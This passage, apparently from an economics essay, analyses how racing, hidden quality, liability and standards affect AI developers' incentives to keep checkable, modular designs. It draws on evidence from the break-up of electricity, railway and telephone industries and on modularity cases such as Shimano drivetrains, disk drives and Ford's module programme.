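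The equilibrium is easiest to find when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. However, the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. Setting the gain equal to the loss $\varepsilon/n$ gives

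$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to be the one whose own risk matters, while the reward for cutting corners stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners most. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, again up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. A close rival therefore makes the leader less careful. With $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

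| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The paper is well known for finding that more teams and more information can each raise the danger, but neither does so in every comparison. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win. With $\mu=6$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both low, public information can be safer than private information, although having no information is never more dangerous than either.

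Some behavioural evidence supports the model's assumption about weak teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The model's other main assumption, that each unit of safety reduces competitiveness by the same amount, is harder to defend. For checkable AI, that reduction is the performance lost to modularity, which the model simply assumes.

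Later models vary the trade-off:

- Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical market size firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value.
- *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies the price of computing. When competitors are alike, dearer computing makes them safer only if performance scales faster than safety. Subsidising a firm that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, so paying a cautious developer's monitorability tax could backfire.
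- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to rival countries. Each one values its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, and both cut alignment to the minimum. That follows almost directly from the set-up, because alignment slows capability by assumption and the formula for each country's payoff has no term for accidents.

### If the winner does not take all

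In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race depends on $e$, how much a team loses when another team succeeds. If $e$ is zero, no team has a reason to reduce safety, so every team chooses full safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. In the baseline, the labs use 50% for capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If timing has half as much effect on who wins, they use 8% and the probability falls to 49%. If timing has no effect, the probability falls to 12%, close to the 6% that a common rule on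 computing power for research would achieve.

The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that the prize explains depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research and leaves the prize in place, the probability falls to 33%, and the prize explains only about 39% of the gap instead of 91%. The 75% and the racing speed come from a scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce that speed, so the figures illustrate how the two forces interact but are not estimates of either.

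Economists and lawyers disagree about how large the prize is. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point to user data that improves the product, better internal models that speed up work on the next ones, and customers who find it costly to switch. Critics in Lawfare reply that AI competition has no end point, that knowledge leaks quickly to competitors, and that AI products show few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant. If the critics are right, $g$ is closer to 10 than to 50. A firm would still gain from being slightly ahead each year, so the dilemma could remain, but moderate payments or penalties could solve it.

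Choi and colleagues also show that rivals can make a firm too slow. In their model, two firms choose between releasing a possibly unsafe product now and testing it first. A strong first-mover advantage can make both release too early, especially if their technologies are so similar that both are likely to be safe or both unsafe. But if private testing is imprecise, each firm may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both can then hold back even when releasing both products would maximize their joint profit.

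### What rivals can see of each other

Real developers can respond to one another over time. Suppose the two firms play the original game every quarter and value the next quarter's profit at 90% of this quarter's. Each keeps the checkable design until it finds that the other has dropped it, and then drops it for good. A firm that secretly drops the design first earns an extra 4 per quarter until its rival finds out, and loses 6 per quarter afterwards. This is profitable only if it stays hidden for at least nine quarters. With faster detection, both firms can keep the design without a law or a contract.

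In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find something similar in a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to build capability while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm that slows to the pace of safety research gives up some profit growth, and it gives up more if its rival keeps racing. In one numerical example, holding back together is an equilibrium only if a measure of the disaster risk is at least 0.5, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium once the measure passes 1. Between those values, either outcome is possible, and a firm cannot bring about the better one just by slowing down.

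Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until release. At low risk, firms never hold back together, and at high enough risk they can do so however long the delay before release. At intermediate risk, restraint may last only if the delay is short. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two papers deal with different kinds. Armstrong's teams learn how able their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals have done in time to react. A developer that wants to keep a checkable design needs to know whether its rivals have kept theirs, which is the second kind of information.

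### Checking that buyers cannot see

Buyers often can't tell which firm kept the checkable design, though the game assumes they can. A vendor may show them tidy reasoning steps that had little to do with how the system reached its answer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare buyers of AI to airline passengers, who cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves.

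Suppose buyers believe that half of all products are checkable. They will pay each firm 3 instead of 6, whether or not its own product is checkable. A firm that drops the design still collects the 3, so it gains the full 10 by dropping it, instead of 4. Both firms therefore drop it, buyers eventually realise this, and the payment falls to zero. The liability of 5 that solved the original game is no longer enough, because it would now have to exceed 10.

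George Akerlof described this kind of decline in his work on "lemons", or bad used cars. The economist Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that it is a general feature of markets where sellers know more than buyers, and asked whether minimum quality standards could correct it. Such standards raise welfare in a number of cases but are not generally the best solution. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, a low cost of providing quality is one of the conditions that favour licensing, and Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing. Certification tells buyers which products meet the standard and leaves the others on sale.

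Michael Metzger revisited the model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that the lemons problem is general and that a standard may or may not help. But under a different assumption about suppliers' costs, he rejected Leland's conclusion that such markets will generally supply too little quality. Hidden quality is therefore a reason to consider enforced modularity, but is not enough to justify it. Leland also warned that an industry writing its own standards is likely to set them too high. That warning could also apply to AI developers, because strict rules can keep out smaller competitors.

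### Disclosure, liability, standards and agreements

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that would make competing developers more willing to cooperate on safety. Four correspond to payoffs in the game: a higher reward when both firms keep the design (56), a smaller loss for a firm that keeps it alone (46), a smaller gain for a firm that drops it alone (60), and a worse result when both drop it (50). The fifth is trust that the other firm will cooperate.

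In the original game, trust alone cannot persuade a firm to keep the design, because dropping it pays 4 more even if the firm is certain its rival will keep it. Suppose, though, that a government agency will buy only if it has two checkable suppliers, which adds 6 to each firm's earnings when both keep the design. Each then earns 62, and a firm does better by keeping the design if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to keep it too. Trust now matters, because evidence of a rival's intentions can move a firm's estimate across that threshold and change its choice.

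If buyers can believe a firm's disclosure, the payment for checking depends on what the firm has done. In the example, a firm that drops then gains 4 instead of 10, so both firms still drop unless something else offsets the remaining 4.

Liability can supply the rest of the incentive to keep the design, provided the firm can pay. Suppose dropping the design creates a 1% chance of an accident costing 500, an expected loss of 5. If the firm goes bankrupt after paying 300, its expected liability is only 3, and it drops the design. Askell and colleagues note that this limit on liability leads firms to give too little weight to the worst accidents. But making firms pay for all the harm can also be a mistake, because they do not collect all the benefit. In Choi and colleagues' model, a single firm's timing matches society's interest when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If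 a product brings consumers 40 and the firm 20, the firm should bear a third of the harm. With two firms, liability must also counter the race between them, or regulators must step in directly.

A binding standard removes the option to drop the design, so both firms earn 56. But firms can still compete in other ways. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. In Tsoy's model, strict standards also reduce profits, and the provider may leave the market.

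An agreement without penalties leaves every payoff as it was, so each firm still gains 4 by breaking it. To hold, it needs repeated dealings, monitoring or fines. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) finds that firms have stronger incentives to form a self-regulating body when it has few members and can monitor them cheaply. AI has few leading developers, which helps with the first condition. Askell and colleagues contrast industry schemes run by US nuclear operators and by chemical companies. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

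### Agents, tools and services

Two early arguments about AI lead to different conclusions about how large $g$ will be. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares tools, which supply information and leave every action to a person, with agents, which act by themselves. With a tool, someone can read each proposal before acting on it. Gwern gives two reasons to expect competition to eliminate that step.

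Human approval slows an AI system proportionally more as the system gets faster. Suppose the system spends nine minutes on a job and a person spends one minute approving the result. Removing the person makes the work about 11% faster. If the system becomes ten times as fast, its part takes 54 seconds, and removing the same minute of approval more than doubles the speed. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting errors made by the human on the other side.

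Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also choose just to answer questions, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool. The argument resembles Merton's theorem about options, except that here the less constrained system has the extra choices. It has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the freedom to act has no drawbacks. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

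In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, including services that develop new services. He calls this "Comprehensive AI Services". He argues that customers want specific jobs done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single job needs every ability at once. Developers can test a vision or planning component separately, reuse it in other systems, and have independent systems check one another's work. Drexler finds the practical incentives to build a single, self-modifying agent that does everything "surprisingly weak" because the services could do the same work without losing efficiency or generality. He still thinks someone will probably build such an agent unless others actively prevent it.

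The two arguments overlap, since Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks and Gwern's agent could contain separately tested parts. Gwern was right that developers would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But that does not establish whether an agent made of separately testable parts can compete with one trained as a whole.

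Gwern and Drexler make different assumptions about how much performance a modular design loses. Gwern assumes that separating a system from its actions, or one stage of computation from the next, reduces performance that buyers care about, and that the loss grows as AI improves. Drexler assumes that a well-organised set of services can match a unified system at about the same cost. Neither measured the difference. If Drexler is right, $g$ is small and even modest payments from buyers would keep checkable designs on the market. If Gwern is right, a liability large enough to protect those designs today will be too small for a later generation of models.

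## Industries split up by law: electricity, railways and telephones

The loss that Gwern and Drexler disagree about is easier to study in industries that governments have broken up. Since the 1980s, many countries have split companies that provided a whole service, separating the parts that competitors could supply, such as power stations or trains, from the parts they could not easily duplicate, such as the grid or the track. Governments expected competition to save more than separation would cost. Economists have tried to estimate both amounts from company accounts.

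These laws changed who owned or managed each part but mostly didn't change the engineering. A power station feeds the same grid at the same voltage whoever owns it. The estimates therefore measure what it costs two companies to coordinate work that one company used to coordinate, which only roughly matches the effect of modular design. They leave out any performance a product loses when engineers redesign its parts to be independent, and they include contracts and duplicated offices that a single company with a modular product would not need. An AI developer that builds every stage of its own pipeline would face the performance loss but avoid most of the spending on contracts and duplicated offices.

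### Measuring what an integrated utility saves

Arocena, Saal and Coelli (2009), in *Measuring Economies of Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, attribute the need for coordination in electricity supply to physics. Electricity is hard to store, so power stations must match demand from moment to moment. It also flows along every available path, regardless of the route the buyer and seller intended, and the losses in a line rise with the square of the current. One more sale can therefore congest lines or raise losses for companies not involved in it. A utility that owns both the stations and the lines can take these effects into account when it decides which stations to run, when to close them for maintenance and where to build new ones.

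To put a value on that coordination, economists use a cost function, a formula that predicts a company's total cost from what it produces and the prices it pays. They fit the formula to the accounts of many companies, some integrated and some specialised. Here is a simplified one, in millions of dollars, for a utility that generates $G$ units of electricity and runs $N$ units of network:

$$C(G,N) = 10 + 2G + 4N - 0.01\,GN.$$

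With $G=30$ and $N=20$, the integrated utility's cost is 144. A separate generator would cost 70 and a separate network company 90, or 160 together. The saving from integration, as a share of the separated cost, is

$$\frac{C(G,0)+C(0,N)-C(G,N)}{C(G,0)+C(0,N)} = \frac{16}{160} = 10\%.$$

Of the 16 saved, 10 is a fixed cost that the two companies would each have to pay, and 6 comes from running the stations and lines together. If both outputs double, the fixed saving stays at 10, but the saving from running them together rises to 24 because it depends on the product of the two outputs. Real cost functions also contain squared terms and the prices of labour, capital and fuel.

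Dividing by the separated cost understates large penalties. For this utility, a 10% saving from integration means that splitting it raises costs by 11%, but a 42% saving would mean an increase of 72%.

### What the electricity studies found

The pioneering estimate of this kind is in *The Measurement of Vertical Economies and the Efficient Structure* (Kaserman and Mayo, 1991). *Vertical economies in electric power* (Kwoka, 2002) used a larger sample, and *Economies of scope in electricity supply and the costs of vertical separation* (Meyer, 2012) compared several ways of dividing a utility. For Europe, where the law requires the high-voltage transmission grid to be separated, the broadest study is *Vertical disintegration in the European electricity sector* (Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt, 2017).

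| Study | Sample | Activities compared | Estimated saving from integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaserman and Mayo | 74 US utilities, 1981 | Generation and transmission/distribution | 12% at average size |
| Kwoka | 147 US utilities, 1989 | Generation and distribution | 27% at median size, 42% at average size |
| Arocena and colleagues | 116 US utilities, 2001 | Generation and distribution | 8% at average size |
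| Meyer | US utilities, 2001–2008 | Generation and transmission | about 4% |
| Meyer | US utilities, 2001–2008 | Generation and all networks | 19–26% |
| Meyer | US utilities, 2001–2008 | Distribution with retail, and generation with transmission | 8–10% |
| Gugler and colleagues | 28 European utilities, 2000–2010 | Generation and transmission | 14% at median size, 21% at average size |

All of these estimates favour integration, but they range from 4% to 42%, partly because of the methods used. Later researchers criticised Kaserman and Mayo for leaving purchased electricity in total costs. A distributor with no power stations buys everything it sells, so adding its bill to a generator's costs counts the same electricity twice. Kaserman and Mayo's formula also implied an implausibly large saving of 95% for a utility about twice the average size. Arocena and colleagues suspect that Kwoka's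 figures are so high partly because his measure of distribution included wholesale sales. Gugler and colleagues think that some of the largest estimates may result from cost functions with too few terms for input prices.

A harder problem is that the method needs the cost of a company that does only one of the two jobs, and such companies can be rare. Only about 12% of Gugler and colleagues' 242 observations, or some 29 company-years, come from pure transmission companies. They caution that a quadratic formula may fit such specialised companies poorly. When they allow for differences between countries and years, their estimate for the median utility also falls just short of conventional statistical significance, though the estimate for the average utility remains significant. Specialised companies may also operate differently from the corresponding part of an integrated one. When one team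 allowed for this in US data from 2000 to 2003, it estimated a saving of only 4.4%, according to Gugler and colleagues' survey.

The two oldest samples, from 1981 and 1989, also predate the break-ups. *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution* (Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt, 2008) dates the decisive period to 1994–2003, when state commissions required or pressured utilities to create separate generation businesses. The figures from these samples are therefore predictions of what compulsory separation would cost, based on companies that no such policy had yet divided. Arocena and colleagues expected the penalty to have changed since then, because utilities had better computers and more sophisticated ways of pooling power.

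Meyer's estimates vary by a factor of about five within one country and period, depending on which activities he separates. Meyer (2011), *Benchmarking Economies of Vertical Integration in U.S. Electricity Supply*, compares companies with the best performers instead of fitting a cost formula, and again finds a large cost increase, averaging 19%, when generation is separated from networks and retail. His literature review, *Vertical Economies and the Costs of Separating Electricity Supply* (2012), attributes much of the loss to market risk when generation and retail are separated. When wholesale prices jump, a retailer that has promised households a steady price loses money, while a generator gains. Inside one company, the loss and gain roughly cancel out. This part of the penalty is financial, and a developer that divides its own software into modules would not incur it.

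Gugler and colleagues tested directly whether the loss grows with the need for coordination. They found larger savings from integration in countries with more wind and solar power, whose output changes with the weather, and in countries where generation is spread over more plants or companies. Savings were also larger at utilities with registered patents, which they used as a rough sign of specialised technology. As in the simplified formula, larger utilities saved a greater share of their costs. Running stations and lines together saved about 3% of costs at the median utility and 13% at the much larger average utility.

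### Savings at the power stations

Traditional regulation gave US utilities little reason to cut costs. Regulators set prices to cover a utility's approved costs, so a utility kept any savings only until the next price review. In the second half of the 1990s, many states began planning markets in which power stations would compete to sell their output. Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram's *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (2007) examines the effect on large plants, using data from 1981 to 1999 on 647 of them, nearly all burning fossil fuels.

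Investor-owned plants in restructuring states cut their labour and other nonfuel expenses by 3–5% for the same output, compared with similar plants in states that did not restructure. Compared with government and cooperative plants, which the reforms hardly affected, they cut labour by 6% and nonfuel expenses by 12%. Nearly all the savings relative to other investor-owned plants came from plants that had been wasteful before the reforms, about 10–12% each, while those that had been efficient barely changed. Fuel use showed no clear improvement, but the data were too coarse to rule out gains of 0.5% or 1%, which would be worth a lot of money.

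Subtracting these savings from the penalties in the table would be a mistake. If nonfuel expenses at the plants are a fifth of a utility's total costs, a 5% reduction saves 1% of the total, which is less than Meyer's smallest estimate of the loss. But Fabrizio and colleagues expected the largest gains to come from better decisions about which plants to build, and it was too early to measure those. They also did not count the loss of coordination or the higher prices that a generator with market power might charge.

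The savings they found may not even come from separation. They counted a state as restructuring from its first formal hearing, often years before its market opened, and most public data stopped covering a plant once a utility sold it to an outside company. They therefore mostly observed utilities cutting costs, in anticipation of competition, at plants the utilities still owned. A company may be able to get this benefit without splitting itself up.

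Regulation also explains why utilities could survive an extra cost that might ruin an AI developer. When a law splits every utility in a state, none of them can win customers by staying integrated. In the two-firm game, this means $g$ is zero, and customers pay the extra cost through their bills. The electricity estimates are evidence of how large a cost difference can be, but not of how many customers a company would lose if its rivals did not bear the same extra cost.

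### Tracks and trains

European law has required railways to separate track management from train operation, at least into divisions with their own accounts. Some countries created entirely separate companies, while others kept both activities under one holding company. Japan's passenger railways remained integrated. Early studies of separation disagreed widely. One found that rail operating costs in Sweden fell by about 10% after the split, although Sweden was also introducing competitive tendering. Another estimated that separating tracks from freight operations in the United States would reduce technical efficiency by 20–40%.

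Mizutani and Uranishi (2013), in *Does vertical separation reduce cost?*, found that separation tended to lower costs on quiet networks and raise them on busy ones. They fitted a cost function to 30 railways in 23 European and East Asian countries from 1994 to 2007 and let the effect of separation vary with train density, the number of trains that use an average stretch of line each day.

Their working paper, Mizutani and Uranishi (2011), gives the reasoning. On a line with ten trains a day, a track company can inspect and repair the rails between trains, and a simple contract with the train operator is enough. It can also specialise, or hire outside crews when it needs them. With 150 trains a day, almost any repair causes delays, so the two companies need detailed agreements about access, safety, insurance and compensation, and each has reasons to protect its own interests. In an integrated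 railway, a senior manager can decide whether the repair or the train comes first. Delays make coordination harder still, because a late train on a busy line holds up the trains behind it and someone must quickly choose which one waits.

A follow-up that extended the data to 2010, *Comparing the Costs of Vertical Separation, Integration, and Intermediate Organisational Structures*, added holding companies to the comparison. It again found that the cheapest structure depended on how much traffic a network carried and of what type. The newest study, Smith, Sun and Mizutani (2026), in *The cost effects of investment coordination under alternative vertical structures*, covers 33 railways and runs to 2017. Its preferred estimates give the following difference in the logarithm of cost between a fully separated railway and an integrated one:

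$$-0.090 + 0.319\,\ln\!\left(\frac{V}{\bar V}\right) - 0.099\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I}{\bar I}\right).$$

$V$ is train density, $I$ is infrastructure investment per train-kilometre, and $\bar V$ and $\bar I$ are their sample averages. The average density is 64 trains a day. With investment at its average, the estimates imply these differences from an integrated railway:

| Trains per day | Full separation | Holding company |
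|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27% cheaper | 14% cheaper |
| 64 | 9% cheaper | 5% cheaper |
| 128 | 14% dearer | 5% dearer |

Full separation breaks even at about 85 trains a day. The holding company's cost rises less steeply with traffic, as one would expect if a common parent can settle some disputes. However, its 5% advantage at average density is not statistically significant.

More surprisingly, separated railways did relatively better when investment was high, even though track and train companies might be expected to coordinate investment badly. Doubling investment moves the break-even point from 85 trains a day to about 105. It is hard to tell why, because the data do not distinguish new lines from the renewal of old ones.

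These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. For the quietest railway in the sample, with about eight trains a day, the formula implies that separation cuts costs by more than half, which is not credible. The formula also fails a standard check in most of the data. A company that minimises its costs will use less of an input when its price rises, but the formula reflects this for only 12% of the observations. Smith and colleagues note that earlier railway studies had similar trouble, and forcing the formula to pass would make it less flexible. Six of the 33 railways are Japanese companies that remained integrated, so some of the apparent effect of structure on busy networks may come from other features of Japanese railways.

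The direction of the result is better supported than its size. All three studies found the same direction, and a review of the academic literature by E.CA Economics (2024) also concluded that neither structure is strictly better and that train density and the mix of traffic affect the choice. However, the three studies share authors and much of their data, so they do not confirm the result independently.

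The cost also depends on where a company is split. Smith and colleagues estimate that separating passenger from freight services was associated with about 26% lower costs, though they warn that in several cases the reduction may have come from selling the freight division to a new owner. Still, passenger and freight companies have less to coordinate with each other each hour than a train company and the owner of its track do.

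If the same reasoning holds for AI, the performance lost to a modular design should depend on how often its stages must respond to one another. A voice assistant that has to listen, think and speak at once, like the busy line, should lose more than one that passes along one finished turn at a time, like the quiet line.

### Sharing the telephone network

Telephone regulators tried two kinds of separation. The first was the breakup of AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 under an antitrust settlement. Those companies served most of the United States and had bought much of their equipment from AT&T's own factories. They could now choose other suppliers more freely. Olley and Pakes, whose 1996 study Fabrizio and colleagues summarise, found substantial productivity gains among US makers of telephone equipment between 1974 and 1987, following the divestiture and deregulation.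 Most of the gain came from production moving from less productive plants to more productive ones. This is good evidence that replaceable suppliers can be valuable, but it concerns the factories and does not show whether the telephone network itself became more expensive to run.

The second kind left the company whole but forced it to share its network. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and the European Union adopted a similar rule for local lines in 2000. The most expensive part of the network is the pair of copper wires running from the local exchange to each home. Under these rules, a new company installs its own equipment in the exchange, and a technician connects the customer's wires to it. The new company can then compete on price, speed and service without digging up the street, if the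 regulator sets a rent it can afford.

Economists still dispute whether these rules discouraged investment. Suppose a telephone company can replace its copper with optical fibre for 100. The fibre will earn 150 if demand is strong and 70 if it is weak, and the two are equally likely. The average is 110, so the company builds. If rivals may lease the fibre at a regulated rent, they will lease it when demand is strong, leaving the company with only 110, but not when demand is weak, when the company still earns 70. The average falls to 90, so the company does not build. The rivals have an option of the kind that Baldwin and Clark valued, but the telephone company bears the cost. A regulator can restore the investment by allowing a rent high enough for the company to earn at least 130 when demand is strong.

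Supporters of access reply that a monopolist has its own reason to delay building fibre. If its copper already earns 30 and fibre earning 110 would replace that income, building adds only 80 to its earnings, less than the 100 it must spend. If rivals on leased copper have already competed the 30 away, building adds the full 110, as long as they have no right to lease the fibre too. Access to old lines can therefore encourage investment even though access to new ones discourages it. Leasing has an equally uncertain effect on the new companies. It lets them find customers before they build their own networks, but a very low rent removes their reason to build.

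A cost function fitted to one period's accounts would miss most of this, because it compares companies using the technology they already have. The copper network later provided an example. Signals on neighbouring wires interfere with one another, which limits their speed. Engineers developed a technique called vectoring, which measures the interference across a whole cable and cancels it, but it works best when one operator controls every pair of wires in the cable. Under compulsory access, several companies commonly shared a cable. Some European regulators responded by restricting access to the wires and having the established company carry its rivals' traffic over its own equipment instead. Dividing a cable among companies sacrificed little speed before vectoring existed, and no study of their accounts could have predicted that it would later sacrifice much more.

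## Case studies and company data on modular products

Most manufacturers can choose between modular and integral designs and switch later, whereas a utility or telephone company has little choice once a law has divided it. Detailed histories of bicycles, disk drives and cars describe what happened when companies switched, and a few studies look for similar effects across many companies.

### How Shimano closed the bicycle drivetrain

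In the early 1980s, bicycle drivetrains were highly modular, and any firm's chain worked with any other firm's derailleur (the part that pushes the chain from one sprocket to the next). *The Power of Integrality* (Fixson and Park, 2007) follows six parts: shifters, derailleurs, freewheels (the cluster of sprockets on the rear wheel), chains, hubs and brake levers. More than 50 firms competed, and over half of them made three or fewer of the six parts. In 1984, only 5.6% of new road models had all six from a single supplier.

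Changing gear on a bicycle used to take some skill, because the rider had to move a lever by just the right amount. In 1985, the Japanese firm Shimano introduced a lever with preset positions, so that each click moved the chain exactly one sprocket. This works only if the cable pulled by each click moves the derailleur by the distance between sprockets. If the sprockets are 5 mm apart and a mismatched derailleur moves 5.3 mm per click, the chain is off by 0.3 mm after one click, which may not matter, but after four it is off by 1.2 mm and may rub or slip. With the old lever, the rider corrected such errors by hand, which is why parts from different firms could work together.

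Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain as a set, and they no longer worked with other firms' parts. It put the system in its top road range first, then in a mid-priced range in 1986 and a cheaper one in 1987. In 1989 it added HyperGlide, a freewheel that let riders change gear while pedalling hard, which also tied the hub to the set.

| Share of new models | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
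|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road bicycles with Shimano's click system | 3% | 23% | 29% | 51% | 46% | 57% |
| Mountain bicycles with Shimano's click system | none | none | 50% | 77% | 70% | 78% |

By 1990, 94% of new bicycle models of both types had all six parts from one supplier. Fixson and Park counted models in a magazine's database, not sales, so a model that sold 500 counts as much as one that sold 50,000. But the change is so large that it would probably appear in sales figures too.

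Shimano's rivals copied the idea quickly. SunTour had its own click system in 1986, and Campagnolo and Sachs-Huret had theirs in 1987. They still lost ground, which Fixson and Park attribute to three mechanisms that affected different firms. Specialists lost their market, because a firm that made only chains could sell to ever fewer bicycle makers and had no complete system to offer instead. Firms with a full range had to compete on how well the whole set worked, when previously they could win with one good part. These firms also found it hard to tell what made Shimano's set better, and needed several years to catch up.

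Pil and Cohen give a general reason for this last difficulty in *Modularity*. A rival that wants to copy a product has to work out which parts produce which results, and this takes more experiments the more the parts interact. A rival can test two versions of each of six parts in 12 trials if the parts work independently, but may need to test all 64 combinations if they all interact. Copying most of an integral design may also bring little of its performance, because one wrong part can stop the others from working well.

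Fixson and Park checked whether advertising or prices could explain Shimano's success, and found no clear difference between the three leading firms in advertising pages or price range. The rise of mountain biking did help Shimano. Mountain bicycles went from almost nothing to nearly half of new models during the decade, and riders on rough ground particularly value changing gear without taking a hand off the handlebar. It also helped that Shimano gave dealers the special tools for free and sent technicians to train them. A single case can't show how much of Shimano's growth came from the design and how much from good timing.

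Shimano already made all six parts before 1985, and it became dominant after it integrated them. It therefore needed engineers who understood every part, but it did not need market power to impose its design. In terms of the two-firm game, this market had a very large $g$, the sales a firm takes by dropping the modular design. Riders got better gear changes but lost the freedom to mix parts, often even between Shimano's own ranges.

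### Disk drives and the modularity trap

In *The Modularity Trap* (1999), Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki studied firms hurt by such a change. Their example was the hard disk drive, which stores data as magnetic patterns on a spinning disk and reads and writes them with a tiny head. While head technology was stable, a drive maker could buy heads and disks from specialists and concentrate on assembling good drives.

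Magnetoresistive heads, which reached the market in the early 1990s, disrupted this arrangement. Older heads read data from the voltage that the moving magnetic pattern creates in a coil, while magnetoresistive heads read it from changes in the electrical resistance of a thin strip. The newer method gives a stronger signal from smaller patterns but needs a steady current and different electronics. The signal also depends closely on the disk's coating and the head's height above the disk. Engineers therefore had to develop the head, the disk and the electronics together, at least at first.

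IBM, which developed all of these itself, led the change. Firms organised around buying standard parts were in a weaker position because they had few people who understood how a change in one part would affect the others. That knowledge had seemed unnecessary while the interfaces were stable. A firm can save money for years by not employing these people, and then find that it can't use the next technology without them.

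Baldwin and Clark's option model does not include this cost. The right to adopt a better head is worth little if the head doesn't fit the existing interface. In *Quantifying the emergence of modularity trap*, Bouamama and Shibata therefore argue that a firm choosing a modular architecture often needs to predict future shifts in technology as well as analyse its present market. This is difficult, so a firm could instead keep a small team that understands the whole product as insurance, though it would have to pay for the team even in years when nothing changes.

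### How carmakers tried to copy the computer industry

In the car industry, a "module" is a large group of neighbouring parts that a supplier assembles and the carmaker installs in one step. *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and ‘Modularity’-as-Frame* (MacDuffie, 2013) traces this definition to two changes in production. In the 1970s, carmakers began to build bulky units such as seats on separate lines, where workers did not have to lean into the car's body. From the 1980s, US carmakers passed this work to suppliers, which often paid lower wages.

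Such modules make assembly easier, but they do not meet Ulrich's condition that each component should have one function. An instrument panel contains parts of the steering, heating, entertainment and safety systems, and most of these systems also need parts elsewhere in the car. Noise and vibration depend on the whole car, so engineers cannot fully assess them until it is complete.

By the late 1990s, car executives hoped that suppliers would design whole modules with little supervision, which went well beyond the earlier goal of easier assembly. They had watched specialised suppliers make personal computers better and cheaper very quickly. One academic predicted that Chrysler would become "the Compaq of the auto industry".

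In 1999 a Ford task force divided the entire car into 19 modules, using the industry's assembly-based definition, and invited suppliers to propose designs. Visteon, a parts maker that Ford was spinning off, offered a new instrument panel, which it expected to be 44% lighter and 20% cheaper than a conventional one, with 30% fewer defects. Ford's engineers liked it, and one was willing to pay an extra \$5 to \$10 per car because it made room for a huge glove box. But the wiring did not meet Ford's requirements for heat and vibration, the circuit cards also had vibration problems, and the windscreen blocked the lid that was supposed to open for upgrades.

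Visteon's panel was quite integral inside. A single casing provided the structure and housed the fan motor, an example of the function sharing that Ulrich described. The panel's problems came from conditions in the rest of the car, and closer work with Ford might have revealed them earlier. But Visteon wanted more independence, and Ford's engineers were already duplicating much of Visteon's work to check it, which used up the expected savings.

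Other modules failed for more ordinary reasons. A front-end module would have saved 20 pounds, but the assembly plant had no room to install it in one step. No supplier could make the complete door module. The team redesigning one vehicle for 2005 planned to use all 19 modules, but its chief engineer told the researchers that "we didn't use a single module". Ford disbanded the task force in 2001. The engineering problems were probably not the only reason, because the chief executive who had championed the plan left that year during a controversy over tyre failures and rollover accidents.

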